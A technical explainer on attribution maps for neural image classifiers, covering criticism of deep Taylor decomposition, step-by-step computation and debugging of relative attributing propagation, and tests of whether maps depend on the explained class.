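Expanding one neuron at a time does not necessarily avoid the problem. A single ReLU has only an active side and an inactive side, but in a deep network the relevance of a neuron also depends on the neurons above it. For example, suppose a neuron C sits on top of the small layer, with weight −1 on A and weight 1 on B. Its activation, 3 − 2 = 1, is the class score. The z⁺-rule gives all the relevance to B, which passes 0.75 to the first input and 0.25 to the second.

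This split uses the root (0.75, 0.25, 1, 1), where B reaches zero. On the path from the input to this root, C reaches zero first, at (1.5, 0.5, 1, 1). Beyond that point the score is zero and B has no relevance to explain, so the root lies outside the input's region.

Near the actual input, the score equals 2x₂ − x₃. The first input drops out because raising it raises A and B equally, and the two effects cancel in C. An expansion of B's true relevance around a root in the right region would therefore assign the first input no relevance, yet the z⁺-rule gives it three quarters of the total. One could defend the z⁺ result by noting that the first input supplied most of B's activation. That may be sensible to show in a map, but the Taylor expansion no longer justifies it.

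Sixt and Landgraf prove more generally that the region where a layer's relevances are linear always lies inside the linear region of the part of the network from that layer up to the score. Splitting one large expansion into many small ones therefore does not enlarge the region from which roots can be chosen. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth in the worst case, so the region around an input may be tiny. Layer-by-layer expansion can then have the same problem that DTD was meant to avoid in whole-network expansion, where the nearest root was too close to the image to be informative.

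Their result treats all the relevances in a layer together, but a single neuron can have a wider choice of roots. In the small layer without C, neuron A could use (1, 1, 3, 1) as its root. B is inactive at that point, so the gradient of the total score is different, but the expansion of A is still exact because A's relevance doesn't depend on B. The restriction becomes serious when the layers above make one neuron's relevance depend on other neurons, as C does.

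### What non-positive biases guarantee

DTD requires biases to be zero or negative, partly so that the origin is a root of the network. Sixt and Landgraf give the counterexample of a neuron that computes max(0, x − 1), with an input of 3 and an output of 2. At the origin, its output and slope are both zero, so an expansion there assigns the input no relevance. The neuron's usable root is x = 1, the edge of its active region, where the slope from the active side is 1 and the input gets all 2 units of relevance.

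The bias condition guarantees that the z⁺ path reaches a root of the single neuron, but not that the rest of a deep network stays in the same region along that path.

Networks without biases are a special case. Shrinking the whole input towards the origin shrinks every activation by the same factor, so no ReLU switches on or off before the input reaches zero. The origin therefore lies on the edge of the input's region, and LRP-0 has a valid root for the entire network. This is another reason why LRP-0 agrees with gradient times input in these networks.

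### Fixed roots and moving roots

Even if every root is in the right region, a user still has to choose how each root should change with the input. Sixt and Landgraf show that this choice largely determines what DTD computes.

Suppose the roots are locally constant, so that small changes to the input leave them where they are. The relevance of pixel i is then

R_i(x) = R_i(x̃) + g_i · (x_i − x̃_i)

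where g_i is the gradient of the class score with respect to that pixel. If the root is the origin and relevance is zero there, this is gradient times input. The result follows from the chain rule. Each expansion multiplies a slope by a distance, and if the root doesn't move, differentiating that product returns the original slope. Repeating the step down to the pixels gives the ordinary gradient.

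A fixed root for each region is a natural choice because a user would need to search only once per region, and DTD doesn't require the root to vary smoothly between regions. But the resulting map can jump at region boundaries just as the gradient does, and Montavon and colleagues wanted something more stable than the gradient.

The usual z⁺ root is not locally constant. It depends on the activations, so the theorem does not mean that z⁺ maps are gradient times input in disguise. For roots that move, write the relevance of a hidden neuron as R_i = g_i · (h_i − h̃_i), where h_i is its activation and h̃_i is the corresponding coordinate of the root. To expand R_i in the layer below, DTD needs its slope with respect to each activation h_k in the same layer:

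∂R_i/∂h_k = g_i · (∂h_i/∂h_k − ∂h̃_i/∂h_k)

The second term in the brackets is the root's derivative. DTD restricts where the root is for the current input, but not how fast or in which direction it moves when the input changes. A user can therefore change the relevance in the layer below without moving the current root.

Neuron A is enough to show how much freedom this gives. We can place a layer beneath it with two neurons that copy the inputs x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, so that A is 3 − 1 = 2. Expanding A around the root (1, 1) gives 2 units of relevance to the first copying neuron and none to the second. We then pass the 2 units down to the inputs, using the nearest root each time. The two coordinates of any root of A must be equal, but their common value can depend on the inputs in many ways.

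| Common value of the root's coordinates | Relevance to expand | Nearest root below | Relevance of (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 1 | x₁ − 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
| x₁ + x₂ − 3 | 3 − x₂ | (3, 3) | (0, 2) |

All three choices put A's root at (1, 1) for these inputs. All three maps conserve relevance and contain no negative values, yet they differ completely on which input mattered. The middle row uses an ordinary direction, that of the z⁺-rule, which leaves x₂ unchanged and lowers x₁ until the two are equal.

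Sixt and Landgraf conclude that DTD can justify virtually any explanation. Their criticism concerns the theory as a justification. Each rule still fixes its own formula and returns the same map every time, so the software doesn't produce arbitrary maps. But if DTD can also derive contradictory maps, a DTD derivation is little evidence that a particular map is right.

Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function such as softplus would remove the sharp boundaries between regions. Roots could then lie anywhere, but a first-order expansion would no longer be exact. Sixt and Landgraf show that repeating the expansion through a network with n layers would also accumulate higher-order derivatives, up to order n. Nobody knows how these chains of derivatives behave.

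### The nearly constant factor

The training-free model avoids differentiating the root by treating the factor between a neuron's activation and its relevance as constant. In the copying example, the z⁺-rule would treat the first neuron's relevance as ⅔ · x₁ and pass both units of relevance to x₁. The true relevance under the moving root is x₁ − x₂, so the assumption removes the dependence on x₂.

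Sixt and Landgraf object that the factor can't be constant across all inputs, because a different picture can produce a completely different score. They accept that the factor could be locally constant if the roots stay in the input's linear region, but DTD has no mechanism to keep them there.

Staying in the region isn't enough for the z⁺-rule either, because the factor that multiplies a neuron's activation to give its relevance can change within a region. This factor is a ratio of activations, so it changes as they do. In the network with C on top, B's factor is 1/3 at the actual input. A third of the way to B's root, at (2.25, 0.75, 1, 1), every neuron is still active, so the input is still in its region, but the factor has fallen to 1/4. Two thirds of the way there, it is zero. LRP-0 avoids this problem because its factor is the gradient, which is constant within a region.

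Montavon and colleagues argue that the factor barely changes in a wide layer. This is plausible for a small change to a single neuron, but a root search shrinks all the inputs with positive weights together until the neuron above reaches zero. Width alone gives no reason to expect the approximation to hold under that much larger change.

### A test on a small random network

Sixt and Landgraf checked how often the usual rules choose roots in the input's region. Their untrained network had ten inputs and three ReLU layers of ten neurons each, with random weights and non-positive biases. They drew 1,000 random inputs that gave an output above 0.1, computed the root points explicitly, and compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input.

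If every root were in the right region, the gradients would agree in 100% of cases. For LRP-γ with γ = 1, they agreed in 38.70%. LRP-0, the w²-rule and the z⁺-rule also fell short of 100%. The second check measured how often the network's output at the root was identical to its output at the input. The expected figure was 0%, but for γ = 1 it was 13.85%. Moving from the input to such a root leaves the score unchanged, so the difference between the two cannot explain the score.

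Some of those cases may be harmless. In the pseudocode, the root for a neuron with zero relevance is the input itself, and such a neuron has no relevance to redistribute.

The 38.70% figure is also approximate. Two points with equal gradients aren't necessarily in the same region, because the path between them might cross a region with a different gradient, so the true share could be lower. However, comparing gradients of the whole network is sometimes stricter than a single neuron's expansion requires, as with the root (1, 1, 3, 1) for neuron A.

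It is also unclear which points the test examined. The pseudocode moves each root by an amount proportional to the neuron's relevance R_j. The derivation of the training-free model rescales the neuron's weights by the constant factor, which makes the distance proportional to z_j instead. Both versions send the same relevance to the layer below, so agreement with other software can't show which one the code uses, but their roots coincide only where R_j equals z_j. If the code follows the pseudocode, some of the tested points below the top layer are not the roots given by Montavon and colleagues' derivation.

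Sixt and Landgraf wanted to disprove a general claim, so one counterexample from an untrained network is enough. The network with C on top is another counterexample, and it doesn't depend on how anyone computes the percentage. But the random network cannot provide an estimate for a trained image classifier. Sixt and Landgraf expect larger networks to do worse because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, but that growth rate is a worst-case bound.

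Training also changes the regions. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) tracked upper bounds on the number of regions around MNIST data points, in networks with two and three hidden layers. The bounds tended to fall during the first several epochs of training and then rise. *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) found that different optimisation techniques led to completely different regions even when accuracy was similar. The share of valid roots could therefore differ between two similarly accurate classifiers. The experiment also didn't measure whether a misplaced root makes a map worse at identifying the pixels a network uses.

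### Reasons that do not need Taylor's theorem

LRP is older than DTD, and its rules have other justifications. Neither conservation nor Bach and colleagues' pixel-changing tests depend on a root point, so both remain valid justifications even if the Taylor argument fails.

Noise reduction is another reason to choose a particular rule. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 1 and two contributions, 10 and −9.9. Its net input is only 0.1, so LRP-0 passes down 100 and −99. LRP-ε with ε = 0.1 halves these to 50 and −49.5. LRP-γ with γ = 1 passes down 1.98 and −0.98, and the z⁺-rule passes down 1 and 0. A user who wants to keep large cancelling values out of a map therefore has a good reason to raise γ, whether or not the corresponding root is valid.

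However, the z⁺ result no longer shows that two strong contributions opposed each other. We can't use conservation to decide whether this trade-off is acceptable, because LRP-0, LRP-γ and the z⁺-rule all pass on exactly 1 unit of relevance.

A cleaner map may also look better for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, study backward rules that filter out negative terms, including the z⁺-rule. They prove that in an untrained network with random weights, one hidden layer and enough neurons, such a rule returns approximately the input image, up to its overall scale. This happens because only neurons whose weights point broadly towards the input are active, and adding up those weights without the negative terms recovers the input's direction.

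The theorem covers random weights, and the analysis treats the z⁺-rule's normalisation as a single scale factor, although each neuron has its own denominator. Even so, the theorem is a reason not to accept a recognisable outline as evidence for a rule. Zheng and colleagues interpret these maps more favourably, as showing the input information that a network uses rather than a score for each pixel. That interpretation rests on alignment with the input, not on DTD, and they describe this whole group of methods as lacking a solid theoretical foundation.

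The dispute matters because people have cited DTD as a reason to trust LRP. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2022 overview in which Holzinger and colleagues attribute LRP's trustworthiness and robustness to its theoretical basis. Gu, Yang and Tresp had already examined DTD as LRP's foundation and concluded that LRP's explanations did not discriminate between classes. LRP's developers do not appear to have published a direct reply to Sixt and Landgraf's results. In a doctoral dissertation, Sixt (2024) restated the main conclusion that DTD either leaves the explanation under-constrained or reduces to gradient times input.

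LRP-0 is the rule with the clearest mathematical meaning, since it describes how the score responds to small changes, but it is also the noisiest. Raising γ makes the map steadier by giving less weight to contrary evidence, and the z⁺-rule removes that evidence altogether. The w²-rule makes sense mainly at the input layer, when pixel values have no natural bounds. Taylor's theorem gives no guarantee for any of these rules in a deep network with biases, so users have to justify their choice by testing the maps on their own network.

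## How to compute a RAP map

Relative attributing propagation was motivated by the cancellation of positive and negative relevance in LRP-αβ. Nam and colleagues illustrate this problem with two layers whose weights are equal in size and differ only in sign. A lower neuron with a high activation receives the largest share of the positive relevance from one upper neuron and the largest share of the negative relevance from another. The two shares cancel, even though the neuron strongly influenced the activations above it.

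The same pattern appeared in a photograph of a dog. Passing back only positive relevance highlighted the same parts of the dog as passing back only negative relevance. With α = 2 and β = 1, much of the relevance cancelled, leaving a speckle of adjacent positive and negative pixels. Such a map is hard to interpret because neighbouring patches of fur can count for and against "dog".

Cancellation can be appropriate, though. Setting the second neuron of the worked layer to zero leaves the class score at 5, so LRP-0's relevance of zero is correct if the aim is to explain the score. RAP instead measures how much a neuron contributed to the computation, regardless of the sign of its contributions. Both are reasonable to measure, but the −0.5 that LRP-αβ assigns to this neuron is a poor measure of either.

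### Absolute values at the top

RAP treats the penultimate layer differently from all the others. Let S be the score of the chosen class, w_i the weight of penultimate neuron i on that class, and c_i = x_i w_i its contribution. Leaving the bias aside for now, RAP takes the absolute value of each contribution and rescales the results so that they still add up to the score:

R_i = |c_i| · Σ_k c_k / Σ_k |c_k|

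For example, in the network from the previous section, neuron C subtracts A's activation from B's, so the score is 3 − 2 = 1. The contributions are −2 from A and 3 from B, and their absolute values add up to 5. RAP therefore gives A a relevance of 0.4 and B a relevance of 0.6. A's relevance is positive even though A lowered the score. If C added the activations instead, A and B would get relevances of 2 and 3. The ratio is the same, so the finished map would differ only in brightness.

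RAP applies this step only once. In lower layers, negative relevance marks the neurons with little influence, and taking absolute values again would remove the negative signs.

A negative class score inverts the map. If the score were 2 − 3 = −1, A and B would get −0.4 and −0.6, and the most influential neurons below them would get the most negative relevance. Nam and colleagues start from the predicted class, whose score is usually positive, so they would rarely have this problem, but it could occur when someone explains an unlikely class.

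The score includes a bias b that belongs to no neuron. Nam and colleagues spread it over the neurons by multiplying every contribution by (S + b)/S, where they define S as the network's output before the softmax, which already contains the bias. With a score of 5 and a bias of 1, the contributions add up to 4, and multiplying them by 6/5 gives 4.8 instead of 5. The formula works if S is the weighted sum before the bias is added, since the factor is then 5/4.

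This usually affects only the brightness of the map, because every later step is linear in the relevance it receives, but it can flip the sign of the whole map. For example, if the score is 0.5 and the bias is −1, the contributions add up to 1.5 and the published factor is −0.5/0.5 = −1. Dividing the score by the sum of the contributions gives the correct factor, 0.5/1.5 = 1/3.

The same equation also has a misprint, or at least misleading notation. Its right-hand side sums over all the penultimate neurons, which would give them all the same relevance. The accompanying text makes clear that each neuron receives its own contribution.

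### Sharing and shifting in the layers below

In each lower layer, RAP first passes relevance along the positive contributions, exactly as the z⁺-rule does. It then passes an additional amount along the negative contributions. For upper neuron j, let P_j be the sum of the positive contributions and N_j the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. The negative fraction is

φ_j = N_j / (P_j + N_j)

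and the relevance of lower neuron i, before any correction, is

R̄_i = Σ_j ( z_ij⁺ / P_j · R_j + |z_ij⁻| / N_j · φ_j R_j )

The positive contributions have already used up all of R_j, so the second term creates relevance out of nothing. RAP removes this excess by subtracting the same amount from every active neuron in the layer. If Γ is the number of neurons with non-zero activation, then

R_i = R̄_i − (Σ_j φ_j R_j) / Γ for active neurons, and R_i = 0 for the rest.

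In the worked layer, neurons A and B start with relevances of 2 and 3. The top step leaves these unchanged because both neurons raise the score. A has contributions (3, −1, 0, 0), so its negative fraction is 1/4 and its extra relevance is 0.5. B has contributions (3, 1, −1, 0), so its negative fraction is 1/5 and its extra relevance is 0.6.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
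| From A, positive contributions | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| From A, negative contributions | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| From B, positive contributions | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| From B, negative contributions | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Before the shift | 4.25 | 1.25 | 0.6 | 0 | 6.1 |
| Shift | −0.275 | −0.275 | −0.275 | −0.275 | −1.1 |
| RAP relevance | 3.975 | 0.975 | 0.325 | −0.275 | 5 |

All four neurons are active, so RAP subtracts a quarter of the 1.1 excess from each. The total returns to 5, and the fourth neuron's value falls from zero to a negative number.

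The absolute values in φ_j limit the extra relevance. If a neuron receives contributions of 10 and −9.9, dividing 9.9 by the net input of 0.1 would create extra relevance 99 times the neuron's own. Dividing it by the sum of the absolute values, 19.9, creates only about half the neuron's own. Nam and colleagues describe the first version as degenerate, so they chose the second.

The formula also simplifies because N_j cancels, so the extra relevance that neuron i receives from neuron j is R_j · |z_ij⁻| / (P_j + N_j). RAP therefore doesn't treat the two directions quite equally, although Nam and colleagues say that the amount of a contribution matters and its direction does not. The second neuron raised B's activation by 1 and receives 0.75 from B, while the third lowered it by 1 and receives only 0.6. Negative contributions count for less because their denominator, P_j + N_j, is larger. For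 an active ReLU neuron without a bias, P_j is larger than N_j, so a negative contribution always counts for more than half as much as a positive one of the same size.

A neuron with negative relevance passes it down by the same formula. If the fourth neuron had contributions of 2 and −1 from two neurons in the next layer down, it would give −0.275 to the first and a third of that, about −0.092, to the second. Both lose relevance because they influenced a neuron that hardly mattered. The extra negative relevance also counts towards the next layer's excess, so the next shift is slightly smaller.

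In a convolutional layer, Γ is the number of active neurons across all the feature maps (the grids of activations produced by the layer's filters), and RAP subtracts the same amount of relevance from each of these neurons. Nam and colleagues chose a single shift because different feature maps are active in different places, and they wanted to keep the important parts of each. When they summed relevance over the feature maps at successive layers of VGG-16, the positive and negative areas emerged gradually from layer to layer toward the pixels. The summed maps also became paler below each max-pooling layer because the relevance was spread over more neurons, so a paler map doesn't necessarily mean that relevance was lost.

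### The pixels

The last step uses the zᴮ-rule, which deep Taylor decomposition also applies to the lowest layer. The rule never gives a pixel a negative share of a neuron's relevance, so the signs in the map come from the hidden neurons above. A pixel's relevance is negative if the relevance of the neurons it feeds, weighted by its share in each, sums to a negative number. The rule conserves relevance, so RAP does not shift it again.

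Nam and colleagues define the rule's bounds as the minimum and maximum values of the input image. In deep Taylor decomposition, the bounds are the smallest and largest values that a pixel can have. The two definitions give the same bounds for a photograph that contains both pure black and pure white, but not for a washed-out one.

In the worked layer, replacing the permitted range of 0 to 4 with the image's own range of 1 to 3 changes the zᴮ result from (2.29, 1.43, 1.29, 0) to (2.5, 1, 1.5, 0), so the second and third pixels swap ranks. The permitted range is safer because the range of a single-colour image has zero width, which makes the denominator zero.

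### Two meanings of a negative value

The next table adds the effect of removing each neuron, obtained by setting its activation to zero and recomputing the score, which was 5.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score without this neuron | 0 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Relevance, LRP-0 | 6 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Relevance, LRP-αβ (α = 2, β = 1) | 8.5 | −0.5 | −3 | 0 |
| Relevance, RAP | 3.975 | 0.975 | 0.325 | −0.275 |

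The third neuron's only effect is to lower B by 1. Removing it raises the score to 6, so LRP-0 gives it a relevance of −1. RAP gives it positive relevance because lowering B is a real influence. The fourth neuron has no connection to A or B, but it is the only one with negative relevance in RAP.

A negative value in an LRP-0 map therefore means evidence against the class, while in a RAP map it means only that the neuron or pixel had little influence compared with the others. The most negative pixels in a RAP map would be a poor choice for Bach and colleagues' experiment of turning a 3 into an 8, since they are meant to be the pixels that mattered least.

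RAP handles weak negative contributions better than LRP-αβ. When the third neuron's weight on B shrinks to −0.01, LRP-αβ gives the neuron a relevance of −3.99, while its RAP relevance falls from 0.325 to −0.118. That is close to the −0.127 RAP gives the fourth neuron, which is unconnected and contributes nothing.

But the boundary between positive and negative relevance has no fixed meaning. When the relevance from above is positive, a neuron's relevance becomes negative if it was smaller than the shift, and the shift depends on the rest of the layer. Suppose we add 96 more active neurons with no connection to A or B. The excess is still 1.1, but it is now divided among 100 neurons, so the shift falls to 0.011 and the third neuron's relevance rises to 0.589, even though its activation and weights haven't changed.

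The shift also depends on how large the negative contributions are. If A and B had only positive contributions, there would be no excess and therefore no shift, and the unconnected fourth neuron would have zero relevance. Two RAP maps could therefore have very different amounts of blue (the usual colour for negative relevance) even if the parts of the picture that the networks left unused were equally large.

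Within a single layer, every active neuron without a connection to the layer above gets the same value, the negative of the shift. Larger negative values can build up only as negative relevance passes through several layers. So although Nam and colleagues describe their scale as running from highly relevant to highly irrelevant, a dark blue pixel doesn't necessarily have less influence than a pale one. It may have fed many neurons with little influence.

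### Mistakes that a sum can and cannot catch

An implementation can reuse most of the z⁺ code, adding a second copy of each layer with only the negative weights and a subtraction at the end. This works when a layer's inputs are non-negative, as they are after a ReLU. If an input is negative, its product with a negative weight is positive, so the code has to separate the products by sign instead of separating the weights.

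Some ways of getting it wrong are easy to see in the worked layer:

| Mistake | Result | Sum | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the shift | (4.25, 1.25, 0.6, 0) | 6.1 | The total usually grows in each layer |
| Counting all the relevance of neurons 2 and 3 as excess | (3.79, 0.79, 0.14, −0.46) | 4.25 | The total no longer matches the score |
| Dividing the negative part by the net input | (3.75, 1.25, 0.5, −0.5) | 5 | Huge values appear where contributions nearly cancel |
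| Taking absolute values again after the shift | (3.58, 0.88, 0.29, 0.25) | 5 | The map has no negative values |
| Shifting inactive neurons (with a fifth neuron, inactive, added) | (4.03, 1.03, 0.38, −0.22, −0.22) | 5 | Neurons with zero activation have relevance |

The second mistake is easy to make because the published formula for the shift sums the relevance of the neurons in the negative group. The second neuron is in that group because it lowered A, but 0.75 of its 1.25 units came from raising B. Only the other 0.5, which came from lowering A, is excess.

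Captum has a function for its LRP maps that returns the difference between the summed relevance and the model's output. The same subtraction works for RAP and would catch the first two mistakes but not the other three, so a user should also look at the individual values. Relevance should be exactly zero wherever the activation is zero. A correct RAP step can at most triple the sum of the absolute relevance values in a layer, so an increase by a factor of 50 means there is a bug. The limit is three because the negative contributions receive at most as much as the positive ones, and the shift removes at most that amount again. In the worked layer, the sum goes from 5 to 5.55.

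Many neurons have no negative contributions, so N_j is zero and the formula as written divides by zero. The simplified form avoids this because its denominator is P_j + N_j.

A neuron with no positive contributions can still be active if it has a positive bias. For example, with a single contribution of −1 and a bias of 2, its activation is 1. Suppose its relevance is also 1. No positive contributor can receive the positive share, the extra relevance of 1 goes to the negative contributor, and the shift then removes 1 from the layer's total relevance, so the neuron's whole relevance is lost. Nam and colleagues say that their formulas preserve the total, but this is true only if every neuron with relevance has at least one positive contribution.

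One fix is to calculate the shift from the difference between the total relevance before the shift and the total received from the layer above. This guarantees conservation, but the sum will then be correct even if another step is wrong, so it's best to add this fix last.

Each image in a batch needs its own excess and its own count of active neurons. If the code sums these over the whole batch, an image's map will change depending on which other images are processed with it. This error can be detected by running the same image alone and in a batch, then comparing the two maps.

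### What the paper leaves to the code

Nam and colleagues tested RAP on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. ResNet-50 contains batch normalisation and residual connections, but the paper gives no rule for either. The paper was published in April 2020, and the researchers' code, *wjNam/Relative_Attributing_Propagation* (2020), followed in December as version 1.0. They implemented RAP in both PyTorch and Keras and used the Keras implementation for their evaluation. Anyone who cannot reproduce their numbers should compare how the two implementations handle batch normalisation, residual connections and the bias factor at the top before attributing the mismatch to the method.

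After training, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a fixed factor and adds a constant. An implementation can merge it into the preceding layer, as the software in Julia-XAI's *API Reference* does for LRP, or pass relevance straight through it. In RAP's hidden layers, both methods give the same map if the factor is positive. Merging multiplies all of a neuron's contributions by the factor, which cancels from every share, and the constant has no effect because the hidden-layer formulas have no bias term. A negative factor swaps the positive and negative contributions, so only the merged version has the right signs.

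The rule for dividing relevance at residual connections could change a RAP map considerably. In a ResNet, a block's input goes both through the block's layers and along a skip path around them, and the network adds the results. Suppose the skip path contributes 3, the block contributes −1, and the sum has relevance 2. Sharing relevance by signed contribution gives 3 to the skip path and −1 to the block. Dividing it equally gives 1 to each. Treating the addition as a RAP layer with two inputs gives 2 and 0.5, which the shift reduces to 1.75 and 0.25. All three rules conserve relevance, but they send very different amounts into the block, and ResNet-50 has 16 of these additions.

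Where the two routes separate, the relevance from both is added together. Towhee, a library with LRP layers adapted from the code for *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, does this with a layer that copies its input on the forward pass and sums the relevance on the backward pass. It also guards against division by zero. These layers are for LRP, but RAP would add the relevance at a fork in the same way.

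The *RAP* wrapper in PnPXAI, a library of explanation methods, is more convenient, but it lists only linear and convolutional layers as supported. It starts from a relevance of 1 instead of the class score. This is fine if the code also shares relevance proportionally at the top of the network, but it doesn't work with the published bias factor. With a score of 5 and a bias of 1, that factor would be (1 + 1)/1 = 2, and contributions adding up to 4 would become a total of 8 instead of 1 or 5.

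For display, the library also divides the positive values by the largest positive value, and the negative values by the absolute value of the most negative one. If the layer in the worked example were an image, 3.975 would become 1 and −0.275 would become −1. The strongest red and the strongest blue would then look equally intense, although one value is more than 14 times the size of the other, so it's better to read the numbers before this step.

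The wrapper's most serious limitation is that its function accepts a target class but never uses it, and always explains the class with the highest score. A user who requests the map for "dog" in a photograph that the network classifies as a cat gets the cat map. The wrapper would produce identical maps for both classes even if RAP itself distinguished between them perfectly.

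## How to test whether a map depends on the class

A user who gets identical maps for two classes should rule out a software fault like the one in PnPXAI before blaming the method. A quick check is to compare the penultimate layer's relevance for the two classes, which should differ because each class has its own weights there. If the values are the same, the software is at fault. If they differ but the pixel maps match, the class information was lost in a lower layer, probably because of the propagation rule.

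### Comparing two classes

The most direct test is to compute a map for each of two objects that the network recognises in the same photograph. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) did this for the classes "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", using VGG-16 and the z⁺-rule. The two maps looked alike. With both scaled to run from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of their difference, which measures how far apart they are, was only 0.000371.

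Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) tested the usual combination of deep Taylor rules in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*. Using ready-made AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet networks, they made four maps per photograph: one for each of the three highest-scoring classes, and one for ten classes drawn at random from the top 100. The four maps were almost identical and highlighted the same foreground objects.

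This test makes the failure easy to see, but it relies on a few photographs and the viewer's judgement. The display can also mislead, because plotting software often fits the colour scale to the data, which would stretch even a tiny difference between two maps to full red and blue. The difference should have the same colour scale as the maps.

A second version of the test replaces the eye with a number. For each of many images, the user computes one map for the true class and one for a random class, then compares them with the structural similarity index (SSIM). This index works on small patches at the same position in both maps. For patches A and B with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, it is

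SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) · (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the range of the values. Identical patches score 1. When Sixt and colleagues ran this test, one group of methods scored very close to 1 and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

Using a random class does not require photographs with two objects, but nobody has established what SSIM a good method should reach. Some similarity between the maps is justified, because a patch of lake that activates almost nothing in the network should get little relevance for any class. A random class may also have a negative score, which reverses the sign of a deep Taylor map. Gu and colleagues drew their random classes from the top 100 to avoid this.

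A low SSIM doesn't prove that a map depends on the class. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that unrelated noise gets a very low SSIM because its covariance is zero. A method that ignored the network and drew new random pixels for every class would therefore look highly sensitive to class. LRP-0 maps are noisy, which may account for part of their lower SSIM. A score near 1 is easier to interpret because noise can't produce it.

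### How scaling and signs affect the comparison

Suppose a class-insensitive method explains a cat score of 10 and a dog score of 5. If it conserves relevance, every pixel in the cat map has twice the value it has in the dog map, although both maps show the same pattern. The maps therefore need a common scale before being compared.

The original randomisation tests scaled each map by its smallest and largest values, so the result depends on two extreme pixels. Binder and colleagues instead divide by the root mean square of the map's values, which also keeps zero at zero. Scaling by the minimum and maximum moves zero whenever a map has negative values. For example, it turns (4, 1, 0) into (1, 0.25, 0), but turns the negative of that map, (−4, −1, 0), into (0, 0.75, 1).

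Ignoring the sign can hide a difference between the maps for two classes. For a photograph of a cat, a dog and some background, a signed method might give these three regions relevances of (3, −3, 1) for "cat" and (−3, 3, 1) for "dog". The two maps have opposite signs for both animals, but their absolute values are identical. Binder and colleagues cite a case in which Integrated Gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path to the image, failed a randomisation test on absolute values but passed when the researchers kept the signs.

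This objection doesn't help deep Taylor decomposition. If the class score is positive, its maps have no negative values to lose.

A reversed sign can be mistaken for a new explanation. When Sixt and colleagues randomised the last layer of a network, some deep Taylor maps changed sign but otherwise stayed the same, so they compared each new map with both the original and its inverse and reported the higher of the two SSIM scores.

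### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed that a map should change when the network's learned weights change. In the cascading version of the test, the user replaces the weights with random numbers layer by layer, from the last layer back towards the first, and compares each new map with the original. Another version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact.

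The first step of the cascade, randomising the last layer, is similar to changing the class. In a deep Taylor map, a class affects the calculation only through its score and its weights on the penultimate layer. Explaining another class replaces those weights with that class's weights, and randomising the last layer replaces them with random ones. A map that stays the same after this step would probably stay the same for another class too.

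The later steps show how many layers can be randomised before the map changes much. In the 2020 study, the failing methods' maps stayed similar to the originals, with SSIM close to 1, even after the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers of VGG-16.

### Cosine similarity convergence

The remaining test randomises the relevance instead of the weights. The user picks a starting layer, draws two random relevance vectors there from a normal distribution, and propagates both down the unchanged network. At each layer, cosine similarity measures how closely the two vectors a and b align:

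cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It doesn't depend on their lengths, so the vectors need no scaling. Sixt and colleagues call this measure cosine similarity convergence (CSC). If CSC approaches 1 as relevance is passed back through the network, the layers nearer the output can no longer change the direction of the relevance. Plotting CSC for each layer also shows where the information disappears, which comparing finished maps with SSIM cannot do.

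In convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues calculate the cosine across channels separately at each position, so a CSC of 1 doesn't guarantee identical maps. Suppose one relevance vector has channel values (2, 1) on both the left and the right of an image, while another has (2, 1) on the left and (20, 10) on the right. The cosine is 1 at both positions, but the second map is ten times brighter on the right. CSC needs to be read together with the comparison of two classes, which would detect this change.

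The formula gives −1 for two vectors that lie on the same line but point in opposite directions. These vectors have converged too, so it makes sense to use the absolute value.

### Why the z⁺-rule loses the class

The z⁺-rule is a matrix multiplication. In the small layer used throughout, neuron A passes all its relevance to the first input, and neuron B splits its relevance 3 to 1 between the first two. With a row for each lower neuron and a column for each upper one, the matrix is

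Z = [[1, 0.75], [0, 0.25], [0, 0], [0, 0]]

Multiplying the matrix by the relevances (2, 3) gives (4.25, 0.75, 0, 0), the same result as before. The matrix has no negative entries, and each column adds up to 1 because the rule conserves relevance.

A backward pass through n layers multiplies n such matrices, R = Z₁Z₂…Z_n v, where Z₁ belongs to the lowest layer and v contains the score of the chosen class. If the product C = Z₁Z₂…Z_n has rank one, it can be written as cγᵀ, a column vector c times a row vector γᵀ. Then R = Cv = (γ · v)c, which is a multiple of c, so changing the class can change only the brightness or overall sign of the map.

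A conservation check can't detect whether a map depends on the class. Every column of C adds up to 1, so if all the columns point in the same direction, they are equal. Each class then gets the same map multiplied by its own score, and the relevance still adds up to that score.

To see how fast this can happen, suppose every layer has two neurons and uses the matrix [[0.7, 0.3], [0.3, 0.7]]. One class starts with all its relevance on the first neuron, and another starts with all its relevance on the second.

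| Layers passed | From (1, 0) | From (0, 1) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.7241 |
| 2 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.42, 0.58) | 0.9501 |
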